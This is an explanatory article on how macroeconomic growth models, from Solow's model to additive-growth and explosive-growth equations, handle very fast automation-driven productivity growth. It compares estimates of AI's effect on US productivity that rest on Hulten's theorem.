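# How macroeconomic growth models handle sustained, very high productivity growth from automation

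## What growth models measure and what they assume

A macroeconomic growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's total output changes over decades. Economists built most of these models to explain modern growth in rich countries, where output per person has risen by roughly 2% a year and workers have received a fairly steady share of total output. Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines and software, continued throughout that period. If automation raised productivity growth to 10% or 30% a year and kept it there, the models' results would depend heavily on assumptions that matter little at 2%.

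Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. In the simplest models, output comes from two inputs, labour and capital. Labour is the hours people work, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other durable things people have made for use in production. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when each worker has more capital, or when the same hours and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) tracks only the second effect. It is the part of output that measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain.

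The income from production goes to workers, as pay and benefits, or to the owners of capital, as profit, rent and interest. The labour share and the capital share are the corresponding fractions of total income, and they add up to one.

### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits the growth of output among its sources:

growth of output = (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

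The shares can serve as weights because the models assume that firms compete for capital and labour. Under competition, each input earns its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of it. A firm that paid less would lose the input to a rival, as *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) explains. So if capital earns a third of all income, 1% more capital should raise output by about a third of 1%.

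For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of private business outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. Labour here covers both hours and changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as its education. Weights of 0.37 on capital and 0.63 on labour fit these figures. With those weights, capital contributes 1.0 percentage point and labour 0.7, or 1.7 together. The rest is TFP growth, which the bureau puts at 0.8% (the subtraction is slightly off because of rounding). Output per hour rose by 2.2% in the same year. About 0.9 points of that came from more capital per hour, 0.4 from changes in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 from TFP.

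Over longer periods, TFP usually accounts for most growth in labour productivity. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Robert Solow (1987) recalled a calculation published thirty years earlier, which showed that US output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949 and that only an eighth of the increase came from more capital per hour. Boppart and Klenow (2026), in *Chapter 13* of a graduate textbook, find much the same for 1948 to 2020: of 2.37% annual growth in labour productivity, capital accounts for 0.21 points, workers' skills for 0.38 and TFP for 1.79. Their figure for capital is low partly because they attribute growth to capital only when capital grows faster than output, reasoning that better technology itself causes firms to invest more.

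TFP is a residual, so it includes more than the effects of invention. Jones (2015) reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2008. Jones and three co-authors estimate that the better use of talent behind such changes explains 15 to 20% of the growth in output per worker over those years, a gain that did not require better machines. Automation can affect both capital and TFP. A firm that installs robots adds to the capital stock, but TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for.

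### The Solow model

Growth accounting identifies the sources of growth in a given period. To determine whether that growth will last, economists also need a model of how capital builds up. The standard model comes from Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, which describes an economy that saves a constant fraction of its income.

The simplest version keeps the number of workers and the state of technology fixed. Each year the economy produces output Y from its capital K and its labour. People save a fraction s of that output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out (depreciation). Hence:

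change in capital = sY − δK

The other assumption is diminishing returns. With the number of workers fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. In an example with illustrative numbers, output per worker equals the cube root of capital per worker, people save 24% of income, and 6% of capital wears out each year.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Depreciation | Change in capital |
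|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.72 | 1.62 | −0.90 |

Depreciation rises in step with the capital stock, and investment, which depends on output, rises more slowly. An economy that starts with little capital grows quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and comes to rest at 8 units of capital per worker. One that somehow started with 27 units would shrink back to 8. (Solow's original paper measures output after depreciation and lets the labour force grow. The need to equip new workers then plays the part that wear and tear plays here.)

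Higher saving does not prevent this. If people in the example doubled their saving to 48% of income, the resting point would move to about 22.6 units of capital and 2.83 units of output per worker. They would end up 41% richer, but growth would stop again. Earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar assumed that each unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital and labour. They implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving, which Solow found implausible. When firms can vary the mix of capital and labour, as in Solow's model, the permanent growth rate of output per worker does not depend on saving.

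Growth models usually add technology by multiplying labour by a factor B, so that output depends on K and on B × L, often called effective labour. If B doubles, each worker counts as two. A single improvement in B behaves much like an increase in saving. In the example, a 10% rise in B lifts output by about 6.6% at once and by the full 10% after capital has caught up, and then growth ends. Growth per person continues only if B keeps rising. A large one-time gain from automation therefore raises growth temporarily and leaves output at a permanently higher level. A permanently higher growth rate requires a stream of further gains or a change in the assumption of diminishing returns.

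### The balanced growth path

When B rises at a constant percentage rate, the economy settles on a balanced growth path, on which output and capital grow at constant percentage rates and income shares stay the same. In the example, with B rising by 2% a year and a constant workforce, output, capital and wages all end up growing by 2% a year, and the capital stock stays at about three times annual output. The return on capital does not change, because effective labour grows as fast as capital, so diminishing returns never set in.

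Economists wanted a model with these properties because the data seemed to have them. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed regularities in twentieth-century growth, which Jones and Romer (2010) restate: labour productivity and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the income shares all remain stable. The US record fits well. GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), close to 2% a year throughout. Jones calculates 1.76% a year for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% for 1929 to 2007, and remarks that all modern growth theories are built with this steadiness in mind. The steadiness is fairly recent, though. Between the year 1 and 1820, income per person in Western Europe and the United States only about doubled, so the growth rate has risen over the very long run. A constant percentage rate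 is also harder to establish than it looks, since growth by a constant amount each year (additive growth) can resemble it for a long time.

The income shares have been less stable. The American labour share averaged 65.8% between 1948 and 2000, in the figures that Jones uses, and fell to 61.3% by 2012. Even in the stable decades, the shares within individual industries moved a good deal in both directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That series defines the share differently from Jones's, so the gap between 61.3% and 52.7% does not measure a fall, though both series have declined. Labour productivity has meanwhile grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

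Balanced growth also requires a particular kind of technological progress. Capital accumulates as output grows, but labour does not. If capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, labour becomes the bottleneck, and only progress that has the same effect as adding labour can sustain growth with constant capital and labour shares. Hirofumi Uzawa proved a version of this in 1961. Automation does not fit this condition easily, because it lets capital do what labour did. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, therefore expect that machines able to do essentially all work would end both the steady growth rate and the steady labour share.

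### How easily capital replaces labour

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is infinite, they are interchangeable, and firms buy whichever is cheaper.

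The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function builds σ into a formula for output:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·(B·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between zero and one, sets capital's weight in the formula. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × (B·L)^(1 − a), in which capital earns the fraction a of income however much capital there is. The cube-root economy above is the Cobb-Douglas case with a = 1/3.

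The next table shows the effect of σ as capital is added. Capital's share of income starts at one third, and the amount of labour and the technology stay fixed.

| σ | Output when capital doubles | Capital share when capital doubles | Output as capital grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | falls to 20% | never exceeds 1.5 times its starting level |
| 1 | +26% | stays at 33% | has no ceiling, but rises ever more slowly relative to capital already in place |
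| 2 | +30% | rises to 41% | becomes roughly proportional to capital |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the two are complements. Extra capital makes labour the scarce input, the price of capital falls by proportionally more than its quantity rises, and capital's share of income shrinks. Trammell and Korinek compare this to food, which took a larger part of people's spending when it was scarce than it does now that it is plentiful. When the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and the input that becomes abundant takes a growing share of income. They compare this case to factory and handmade goods, where people spent a larger part of their income on factory goods as those became cheap and plentiful.

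The output gains from one doubling of capital, 20%, 26% and 30%, are close enough that an economist looking at a few decades of ordinary growth could easily treat them as the same. The differences become enormous once capital has multiplied many times over, which is the situation a model of rapid automation has to handle. When σ is 0.5, even an infinite amount of capital would raise output by only half.

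The Solow model's main conclusion is that lasting growth in output per person must come from technical progress. This can fail when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one. Solow's 1956 paper includes a case with σ = 2. If saving is low or capital is not very productive, capital and output per worker level off. If saving is high enough and capital productive enough, both rise forever without technical progress, because capital can replace the missing labour. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about σ. Trammell and Korinek take σ to be no greater than one at present, and regard whether AI will raise it as the central question. Models that divide production into tasks use the same formula, with tasks in place of capital and labour.

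### What faster growth would mean

Small differences in annual growth compound into very large differences in output.

| Annual growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 35 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 10.8 times | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 706 times | 2.6 years |

American income per person took about 144 years from 1870 to rise seventeenfold. The same increase would take 30 years at 10% annual growth and less than 11 at 30%. After 25 years of 30% growth, an economy would be 706 times its present size and would need energy, materials and buyers on a scale that no growth model has had to describe. An equation that fits past growth of 2% is therefore weak evidence about growth at 30%.

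Writers on this subject often use "explosive growth" to mean one of two things. Some mean growth at or above a threshold, commonly 30% a year, and others mean growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. An economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would meet only the first definition, while one whose growth rate rose from 2% to 3% over a century and kept rising would meet only the second, at least until its rate reached the threshold. Below, the phrase means growth at a rising rate unless a threshold is given.

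Trammell and Korinek divide accelerating growth into two types. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date (a finite-time singularity). No real economy can do that, and they read such a result as describing a path that an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or some other input that the model leaves out becomes scarce.

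## Constant increments, constant percentages and accelerating growth

Steady growth and a growth explosion can come from the same equation, depending on one exponent. If x is the level of productivity and t is time in years, the equation is:

dx/dt = g·x^Φ

The left side of the equation is the yearly gain in productivity. When x starts at 1, g is the initial growth rate, and the exponent Φ (phi) determines how the yearly gain changes as the level x rises. With Φ = 0, the gain doesn't depend on the level, so growth is additive, and economists call this path of productivity linear. With Φ between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate, g·x^(Φ−1), falls. With Φ = 1, the gain is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential. With Φ above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and growth is explosive.

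For any Φ above 1, the equation leads to a finite-time singularity, and a little algebra gives the date. Dividing both sides by x^Φ and integrating from a starting level of 1 gives, for any Φ other than 1:

x^(1−Φ) = 1 − (Φ − 1)·g·t

If Φ is above 1, the left side is 1 divided by a positive power of x, so it shrinks towards zero as x grows without limit. The right side reaches zero at t = 1/((Φ − 1)·g), which is the date of the singularity. With g = 10%, the singularity is 20 years away if Φ = 1.5 and 100 years away if Φ = 1.1.

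| Φ (with g = 10%) | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years | Level after 20 years | Growth rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (additive) | 1.50 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 10% |
| 1.5 (explosive) | 1.78 | 4 | infinite | 20% |

(An economy that adds 10% once a year reaches only 2.6 after ten years. The exponential row shows 2.72 because the equation compounds continuously.)

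The levels depend only on g multiplied by t, so an economy that starts at 2% growth reaches the levels in the table after 25, 50 and 100 years. After 20 years at 2%, the additive, exponential and explosive paths stand at 1.40, 1.49 and 1.56. Recessions, booms and measurement errors can hide much of differences this small, so economists can still disagree about which law productivity has followed.

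### The case for additive growth

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) tested the usual assumption of exponential TFP growth by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to US TFP from 1947 to 1983. Both fit about equally well. When he extended them to 2019, actual TFP stayed close to the line and fell well below the curve. With the 1947 level set to 1, TFP rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout, which his later work rounds to 0.025.

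A gain of 0.025 was 2.5% of TFP in 1947. Forty years later, when TFP had doubled, the same gain was 1.25%, and by 2007 it was 1%. If growth is additive, the percentage falls only because the level rises, but economists who expect a constant percentage see a slowdown and look for its causes. A constant gain of 0.025 implies growth of about 0.85% for 2025, close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 0.8%, although a single year is weak evidence and the bureau defines TFP somewhat differently.

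When TFP grows by a constant amount each year, output per hour grows by a larger amount each year, because capital grows along with TFP. The percentage growth rate of output per hour still drifts towards zero. If capital earns 30% of income, as in Philippon's main data, output per hour is in the long run proportional to TFP raised to the power 1/0.7, so doubling TFP multiplies it by about 2.7. In the growth equation, TFP with Φ = 0 produces output per hour with Φ = 0.3, the capital share. Philippon put the annual gain at about $1,560 per full-time worker around 2010.

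Whether TFP growth is exponential or additive matters for long-range forecasts even at ordinary growth rates. Philippon projected US GDP from 2020 to 2060, holding population constant. With exponential TFP growth, GDP would double, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times after allowing for uncertainty about the trend. With additive growth, it would rise to 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76.

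### Testing the two laws against each other

One split of the postwar data could favour the additive model by luck, because growth that is exponential on average will sometimes be fast early and slow later. To see how often this would happen, Philippon (2023), in a revision of the paper, simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the average and volatility of postwar US growth. In the actual data, the additive model's ten-year forecast errors were smaller than the exponential model's by about 1.5% of average TFP. The additive model had a larger advantage than that in 98 of the simulated histories (2%), and in 4% of the 2,495 histories in which growth happened to slow down.

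*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison using US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942 to 1946. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the author of *The Facts of Economic Growth*.) The paper lets the expected yearly gain drift over time in the additive model and the expected percentage gain drift in the exponential model, so a change in the growth rate doesn't by itself count against the exponential model.

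To compare the models, the economists first use a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy observations, to estimate each model's trend in every year using only the TFP data up to that year. Each model then assigns probabilities to the possible levels of TFP ten years later. Finally, the economists check how much probability each model assigned to the level that occurred, and combine the results over the whole period. The ratio of the two models' combined results is the Bayes factor, which measures how far the evidence should shift belief from one model to the other.

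They began with 90% of the weight on the exponential model and reduced the updating to a quarter of its normal strength, because the standard calculation assumes well-behaved errors and favors one model too strongly too soon. The weight on the additive model stayed near its initial 10% until about the 1970s, then climbed almost to 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Data from 1909 to 1949, the years Solow studied, hardly change the weights, so Solow's choice of an exponential was reasonable at the time.

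The result is stronger evidence against Φ = 1 than for Φ = 0. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a path that curves upward less than an exponential, which would correspond to a Φ between 0 and 1.

They also compared the models with forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked for ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992, and from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. Converted to TFP, the survey forecasts lie close to the additive model's. So do the council's, except those from 2017 to 2021, which were too optimistic. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two models differ little over ten years of slow growth. If TFP starts at 1 and initially grows 1% a year, it reaches 1.100 under additive growth and 1.105 under exponential growth. Forecasters who expected TFP to grow slowly would therefore match the additive model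 even if they believed growth was exponential.

Evidence from other countries also supports the additive model, which gave better ten-year forecasts for 22 of 23 countries between 1950 and 2022. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its table of forecast errors, so the paper probably switched two labels. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea also rose in nearly straight lines during decades of very fast growth. Those two cases are weaker evidence, because a country that is catching up can copy existing technology, and its growth normally slows as the gap closes. China's record is ambiguous, with a sharp change around 1980.

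The yearly gain has also not been constant everywhere. In the euro area it fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and in Japan from 0.029 to 0.012, measured in units of the US level in 1947. Philippon treats these as real slowdowns, unlike the American one.

Jones and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. In February 2026 they wrote that they had found strong evidence of additive growth across countries and time periods. In the version the National Bureau of Economic Research published in mid-2026, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive". The abstract keeps the Bayesian result, but it now describes professional forecasts and international data as consistent with the additive model and not with the exponential one. It also drops the earlier statement that the additive model provides useful long-term forecasts.

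### Objections to the additive model

The yearly gain has not stayed constant over several centuries. Philippon's 2023 revision follows the most advanced economy from the 1500s onwards and finds almost no growth before 1650, then three eras of additive growth, with the yearly gain jumping at the start of each.

| Era | Yearly gain in TFP (1930 level = 1) | First gain as a share of TFP at the time |
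|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.94% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.4% |

The early figures are approximate because there are no TFP data for those years. Philippon derived a proxy from British output per person, assuming constant working hours and a constant capital share. He used American data from 1930 on, and the switch may exaggerate the last jump. In a series for the United States alone, the yearly gain rose a little more than threefold in the early 1930s, compared with ninefold in the table. He links the jumps to general-purpose technologies such as electric power.

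To account for the jumps, Philippon proposes a mixed model. TFP grows additively in most years, but each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting a new era, which resets the yearly gain to some fraction of the TFP level at that time. Growth is additive only within an era. If every era lasted a century and began with a yearly gain equal to 1% of the TFP level at its start, TFP would double each century, which is exponential growth over a long span. In the historical figures, the fraction rose from 0.35% to 4.4%, so growth across the eras was faster than exponential.

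A line with three breaks is also much more flexible than a plain exponential, because it has four slopes and three dates to adjust rather than one growth rate. A fair test would allow both models the same number of breaks. When critics tried this on the British series, the exponential fitted better, though their search for the best fit was rough. Philippon's own forecasting tests for 1600 to 1914 show little difference between the models, because growth was so slow that a line and an exponential nearly coincide. The evidence for the additive model is stronger for the United States since 1890. Jones and colleagues allowed the exponential trend to break twice and the additive trend only once, and the weight on the additive model still ended near one. The support for additive growth therefore comes mostly from the twentieth century.

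Critics also object that an exponential model with percentage shocks of constant size scores badly even if its trend is right, because it predicts far too much volatility after the Second World War. The standard deviation of US TFP growth fell from 4.9 percentage points before the war to 1.5 after it, although yearly changes in absolute terms varied about as much in both periods. When critics let the shocks shrink over time, most of the additive model's advantage on US data since the mid-1950s disappeared.

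Jones and colleagues reply with two tests on the data since 1890. They let the size of the shocks change up to three times in both models, and the additive model still performed better. They also compared the central forecasts alone, where the assumed size of the shocks matters much less. The additive model's average squared error at ten years was 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. Shock size cannot explain a gap that large, though it probably explains part of why the Bayesian result was nearly certain.

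The finding also depends on how economists define TFP. They can attach technology either to the whole production function or to labour alone. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the second measure is the first raised to the power 1/(1 − a), where a is capital's share. An exponential series remains exponential when raised to this power, but a straight line becomes curved, so at most one of the two measures can grow by constant amounts. Economists must also decide whether to count better education as part of TFP. Philippon tested the four combinations on postwar US data. Two were almost exactly straight, one bent slightly downwards and one slightly upwards, and none of the bends was statistically significant. Exponential growth failed the same kind of test, since the growth rate fell by about 0.026 percentage points a year. The evidence that the percentage growth rate declined is therefore clearer than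 the evidence on which measure of productivity rose by constant amounts.

### Acceleration over thousands of years

On a much longer timescale, growth has been faster than exponential. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), studies gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to the present. The time world output takes to double has shrunk enormously, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant. A shrinking doubling time requires a Φ above one.

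Roodman fitted a version of the growth equation that includes random shocks. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047. In the technical paper behind the article, Roodman calls this prediction implausible but does not think it disqualifies the approach. If the model also includes natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run. In a passage that Vox quoted, he wrote that if the historical pattern continued, there would be another explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI.

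The recent past fits this picture badly, because growth in the rich countries has been stable for over a century. Roodman concedes that a model with more variables might reproduce that stability better than his does. The data for early periods are rough reconstructions that cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. A series of exponential eras, each faster than the last, would produce much the same long-run curve, as would Philippon's additive eras, each with larger increments than the last.

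Past population forecasts show the risk of extrapolating such curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola (the growth equation with Φ = 2) to world population and calculated that population would become infinite in 2026. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. Growth was close to exponential at first and became hyperbolic around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbola gives an infinite population in 2030. The same formula implies population growth of 25% in 2026, but actual growth is below 1%.

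Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, and world output grew mainly because population did. More output fed more people, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that population growth had risen with the size of the population for most of human history. As incomes rose further, parents stopped having more children when they earned more, which weakened this feedback loop and ended the acceleration. The acceleration before 1800 is evidence that such a loop can operate for a very long time. For growth to accelerate again, something would have to take the place of the additional people, such as machines that can do their work.

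### What past growth implies if automation changes the process

Philippon accepts that the growth law could change. *Additive Growth* describes exponential growth in services as nearly impossible without an AI revolution. In an interview for the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he said that a factory in which each generation of robots builds a better one would have exponential growth, but that such cases are rare. He compared the historical jumps to a car changing gear and asked whether AI would be the next gear.

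The column also quotes an objection from David Weil, an economist at Brown University, who thinks inventions already build on each other, since an invention this year gives next year's inventor a better laboratory. Philippon answers a similar argument in his paper. He says a better microscope may lead to new medicines, but this is a single step forward. For growth to be exponential, the medicines would have to help people build better microscopes, and so on. He also considers what would have happened if the United States had put electricity to wide use twenty years earlier. GDP today would be twice as high under exponential growth and about 15% higher under additive growth, and he finds the second figure far more believable. This argument relies on intuition, and it doesn't rule out a lasting benefit between the two.

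One year of fast AI-driven growth would be little evidence of how the following decades would go, because it could come from either a change of gear or a change in the growth law. Under the postwar rule, US TFP is about 2.98 in 2026 and rises by 0.025 a year. For TFP to grow by 10% in a year, that gain would have to rise twelvefold, to 0.30. If the gain then stayed at 0.30, growth would fall to 5% within ten years and 3.3% within twenty. This would be a change of gear, with Φ still at zero. To keep TFP growing at 10%, automation would have to make the yearly gain itself grow by 10% a year, which would be a change in the growth law.

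If nothing fundamental changes, the additive model gives a useful forecast, with TFP growth falling further, to about 0.65% by 2060. The historical record contains only three jumps, so it gives almost no information about when the next will come or how large it will be. Neither statistical model predicted the jump of the 1930s, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. In Philippon's British data, a forecaster in 1830 would have needed about twenty years to recognise that growth had moved to a faster path.

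Additive and exponential growth would be easier to tell apart if growth were much faster. Jones and colleagues calculate that, if the trend is known and the noise is about 1% of TFP, the two paths become distinguishable after about ten years at 2% growth. The same formula gives two years at 10%. In practice, economists would also have to estimate the new trend, which takes longer, but after five years at an initial 10% the two paths would already differ by a tenth.

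The Φ in these equations describes the path that productivity has taken, which depends on at least how much research people do and how much harder each further advance becomes. Over the past century the number of researchers rose greatly, while the yearly gain in US TFP after the 1930s stayed about the same. If automation increased research effort much faster than training scientists ever did, the yearly gains could start to grow even if discoveries kept getting harder at the same pace.

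## Why formulas for small productivity gains fail for large ones

Estimates of what AI will add to output often treat the effect of an improvement as proportional to its size. If making an activity 1% more productive raises total output by 0.05%, then by this reasoning making it ten times as productive (a gain of 900%) raises output by 45%. The reasoning is very accurate for small gains, but for a gain of 900% the true increase could be 7% or 45%, depending on how easily buyers can switch between the activity's product and other products.

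### Hulten's theorem

The usual starting point is a result from Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. It gives the effect on the whole economy when single activities become slightly more productive:

growth of TFP = sum over activities of (sales of the activity ÷ GDP) × (growth of its productivity)

If trucking companies have sales equal to 5% of GDP and become 1% more productive, TFP rises by 0.05%. For a gain this small, nothing else about trucking matters, including how easily firms could switch to rail.

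Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a short proof for a competitive economy with a fixed amount of labour. If one activity becomes 1% more productive, it produces 1% more with the same workers and materials. Buyers value one more unit at its price, so the extra output is worth 1% of the activity's sales. Moving a few hours of work into or out of the activity adds almost nothing to this gain, because under competition the last hour of work is worth the same everywhere (the envelope theorem). If Y is GDP, A is the activity's productivity, p its price and y the quantity it produces, then dY/dA = p·y/A. Multiplying both sides by A/Y gives the theorem.

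The weights can add up to more than one, because the value of steel counts once when the mill sells it and again in the price of a car. This double counting is correct because more productive steel mills also help carmakers. If an improvement makes only the workers in an activity more productive, the right weight is their pay divided by GDP. *AI and productivity* (haskelecon blog, 2025) explains a calculation of this kind by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If cognitive work earns 60% of all income and AI makes it 30% more productive, output rises by 18%.

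The theorem also requires prices to match costs. In *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics*, an essay on his research, Baqaee (2021) explains that when firms charge more than their costs, sales misstate an activity's importance, and moving workers between firms changes total output even when the productivity gain is tiny. He and his co-authors estimate that removing these markups would raise US TFP by about 20%, so the assumption matters.

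### Two estimates from one formula

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will add to US TFP over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Each of these is a product of two numbers, so the estimate has four inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

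| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's published upper bound is 0.66%, slightly less than these rounded inputs imply. That is under 0.07 percentage points a year, compared with Aghion and Bunel's estimate of about 0.7.

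The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if language models could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that at current costs US firms would gain from automating only that fraction of suitable visual tasks. The 27% is the average from two experiments, one with customer-service agents and one with writers. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no clear measure of success for a system to learn from. He lowers the estimate to 0.53% to account for this.

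Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that starts from the abilities a job requires instead of its list of tasks. The study measures the share of tasks exposed, and they assume the share of GDP is similar. They raised the second input to 50% because the cost of computing has been falling by 22% a year, which will make AI worth using in more places. For the third, they included an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had excluded it because its task was so narrow. The higher exposure triples the estimate, the higher profitability more than doubles it, and the larger saving adds another half. Together, these three changes account for the whole tenfold gap.

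Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year using the lowest and highest values they found in the literature. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, three economists at the OECD, also extended Acemoglu's method and got 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on the blog himaginary (2025).

### What newer inputs give

Most of these inputs describe AI as it was in 2023 or early 2024. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the productivity figure with results from an experiment in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, either with one of 13 AI models or without AI. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute, mostly because they worked faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. If that trend continues to the middle of the coming decade, people using AI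 would be 175% more productive than those working without it. Acemoglu's formula then gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20% over ten years.

This is roughly 28 times the product of Acemoglu's inputs. The higher productivity figure accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of more than four comes from dropping the 23%, on the assumption that AI will be cheap enough to be profitable in every exposed task.

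The calculation also uses a productivity gain where the formula requires a cost saving. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast is 175% more productive but saves 64% of the time. With 64%, the formula gives about 7%. With logarithms, the usual way of applying Hulten's theorem, it gives about 12%. The choice of measure hardly matters for small gains, because a worker who becomes 10% more productive saves 9.1% of the time, and the logarithmic gain is 9.5%. When productivity nearly triples, the choice changes the answer by a factor of almost three.

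In November 2025, Anthropic had its AI system, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI saved 80% of that time. Anthropic converted the savings to logarithms, weighted them by each task's share of US wages and assumed no savings on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted these models over ten years. The corresponding figure for TFP, which leaves out the effect of extra capital, is about 1.1% and is the one comparable with Acemoglu's.

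Saving 80% of the time means working five times as fast, and the logarithm of five is 1.6. So a gain of 18% over the decade requires such savings on only about 11% of the wage bill. The time estimates are the weak part of this calculation, because they omit the time people spend checking or correcting the work after a conversation ends, and because randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, and in some cases found that the work took longer. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how often Claude succeeds. On requests that reach Claude through other companies' software, it succeeded about 60% of the time when the task would take a person under an hour, and about 45% when it would take more than five hours. The technology news site The Decoder reported that counting the failures roughly halved the productivity estimate.

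### How shares move as productivity moves

Today's sales share becomes the wrong weight as productivity rises, so better inputs would not make the formula accurate for large gains. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the US electricity industry. Each had sales of about 4% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that the same setback to either would reduce GDP equally. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage, because Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere.

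Baqaee and Farhi extend the theorem by adding a second term. If λ is the activity's sales share and A its productivity, starting at 1, then

log of output ≈ λ·log A + ½·λ′·(log A)²

where log of output is measured from its starting level and λ′ is the rate at which the share changes as log A rises. When the share stays constant, λ′ is zero and the original theorem is exact in logarithms. When labour can move freely between activities and is the only scarce input, λ′ = λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1), with σ as the elasticity of substitution between products.

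As with capital and labour, σ determines whether the activity's share of spending rises or falls as it becomes more productive. If the products are complements (σ below one), the share falls and each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the economy; if they are substitutes (σ above one), the share rises and each improvement applies to a larger part. The share stays constant only at σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. Economists often choose that case because it is simple and fits balanced growth, but holding the share constant removes the curvature that matters most when gains are large.

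The same thing can happen inside a job. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who uses AI to write reports faster but still has to travel to each house. Inspections become a larger part of the working day, so further improvements in report writing save less and less time.

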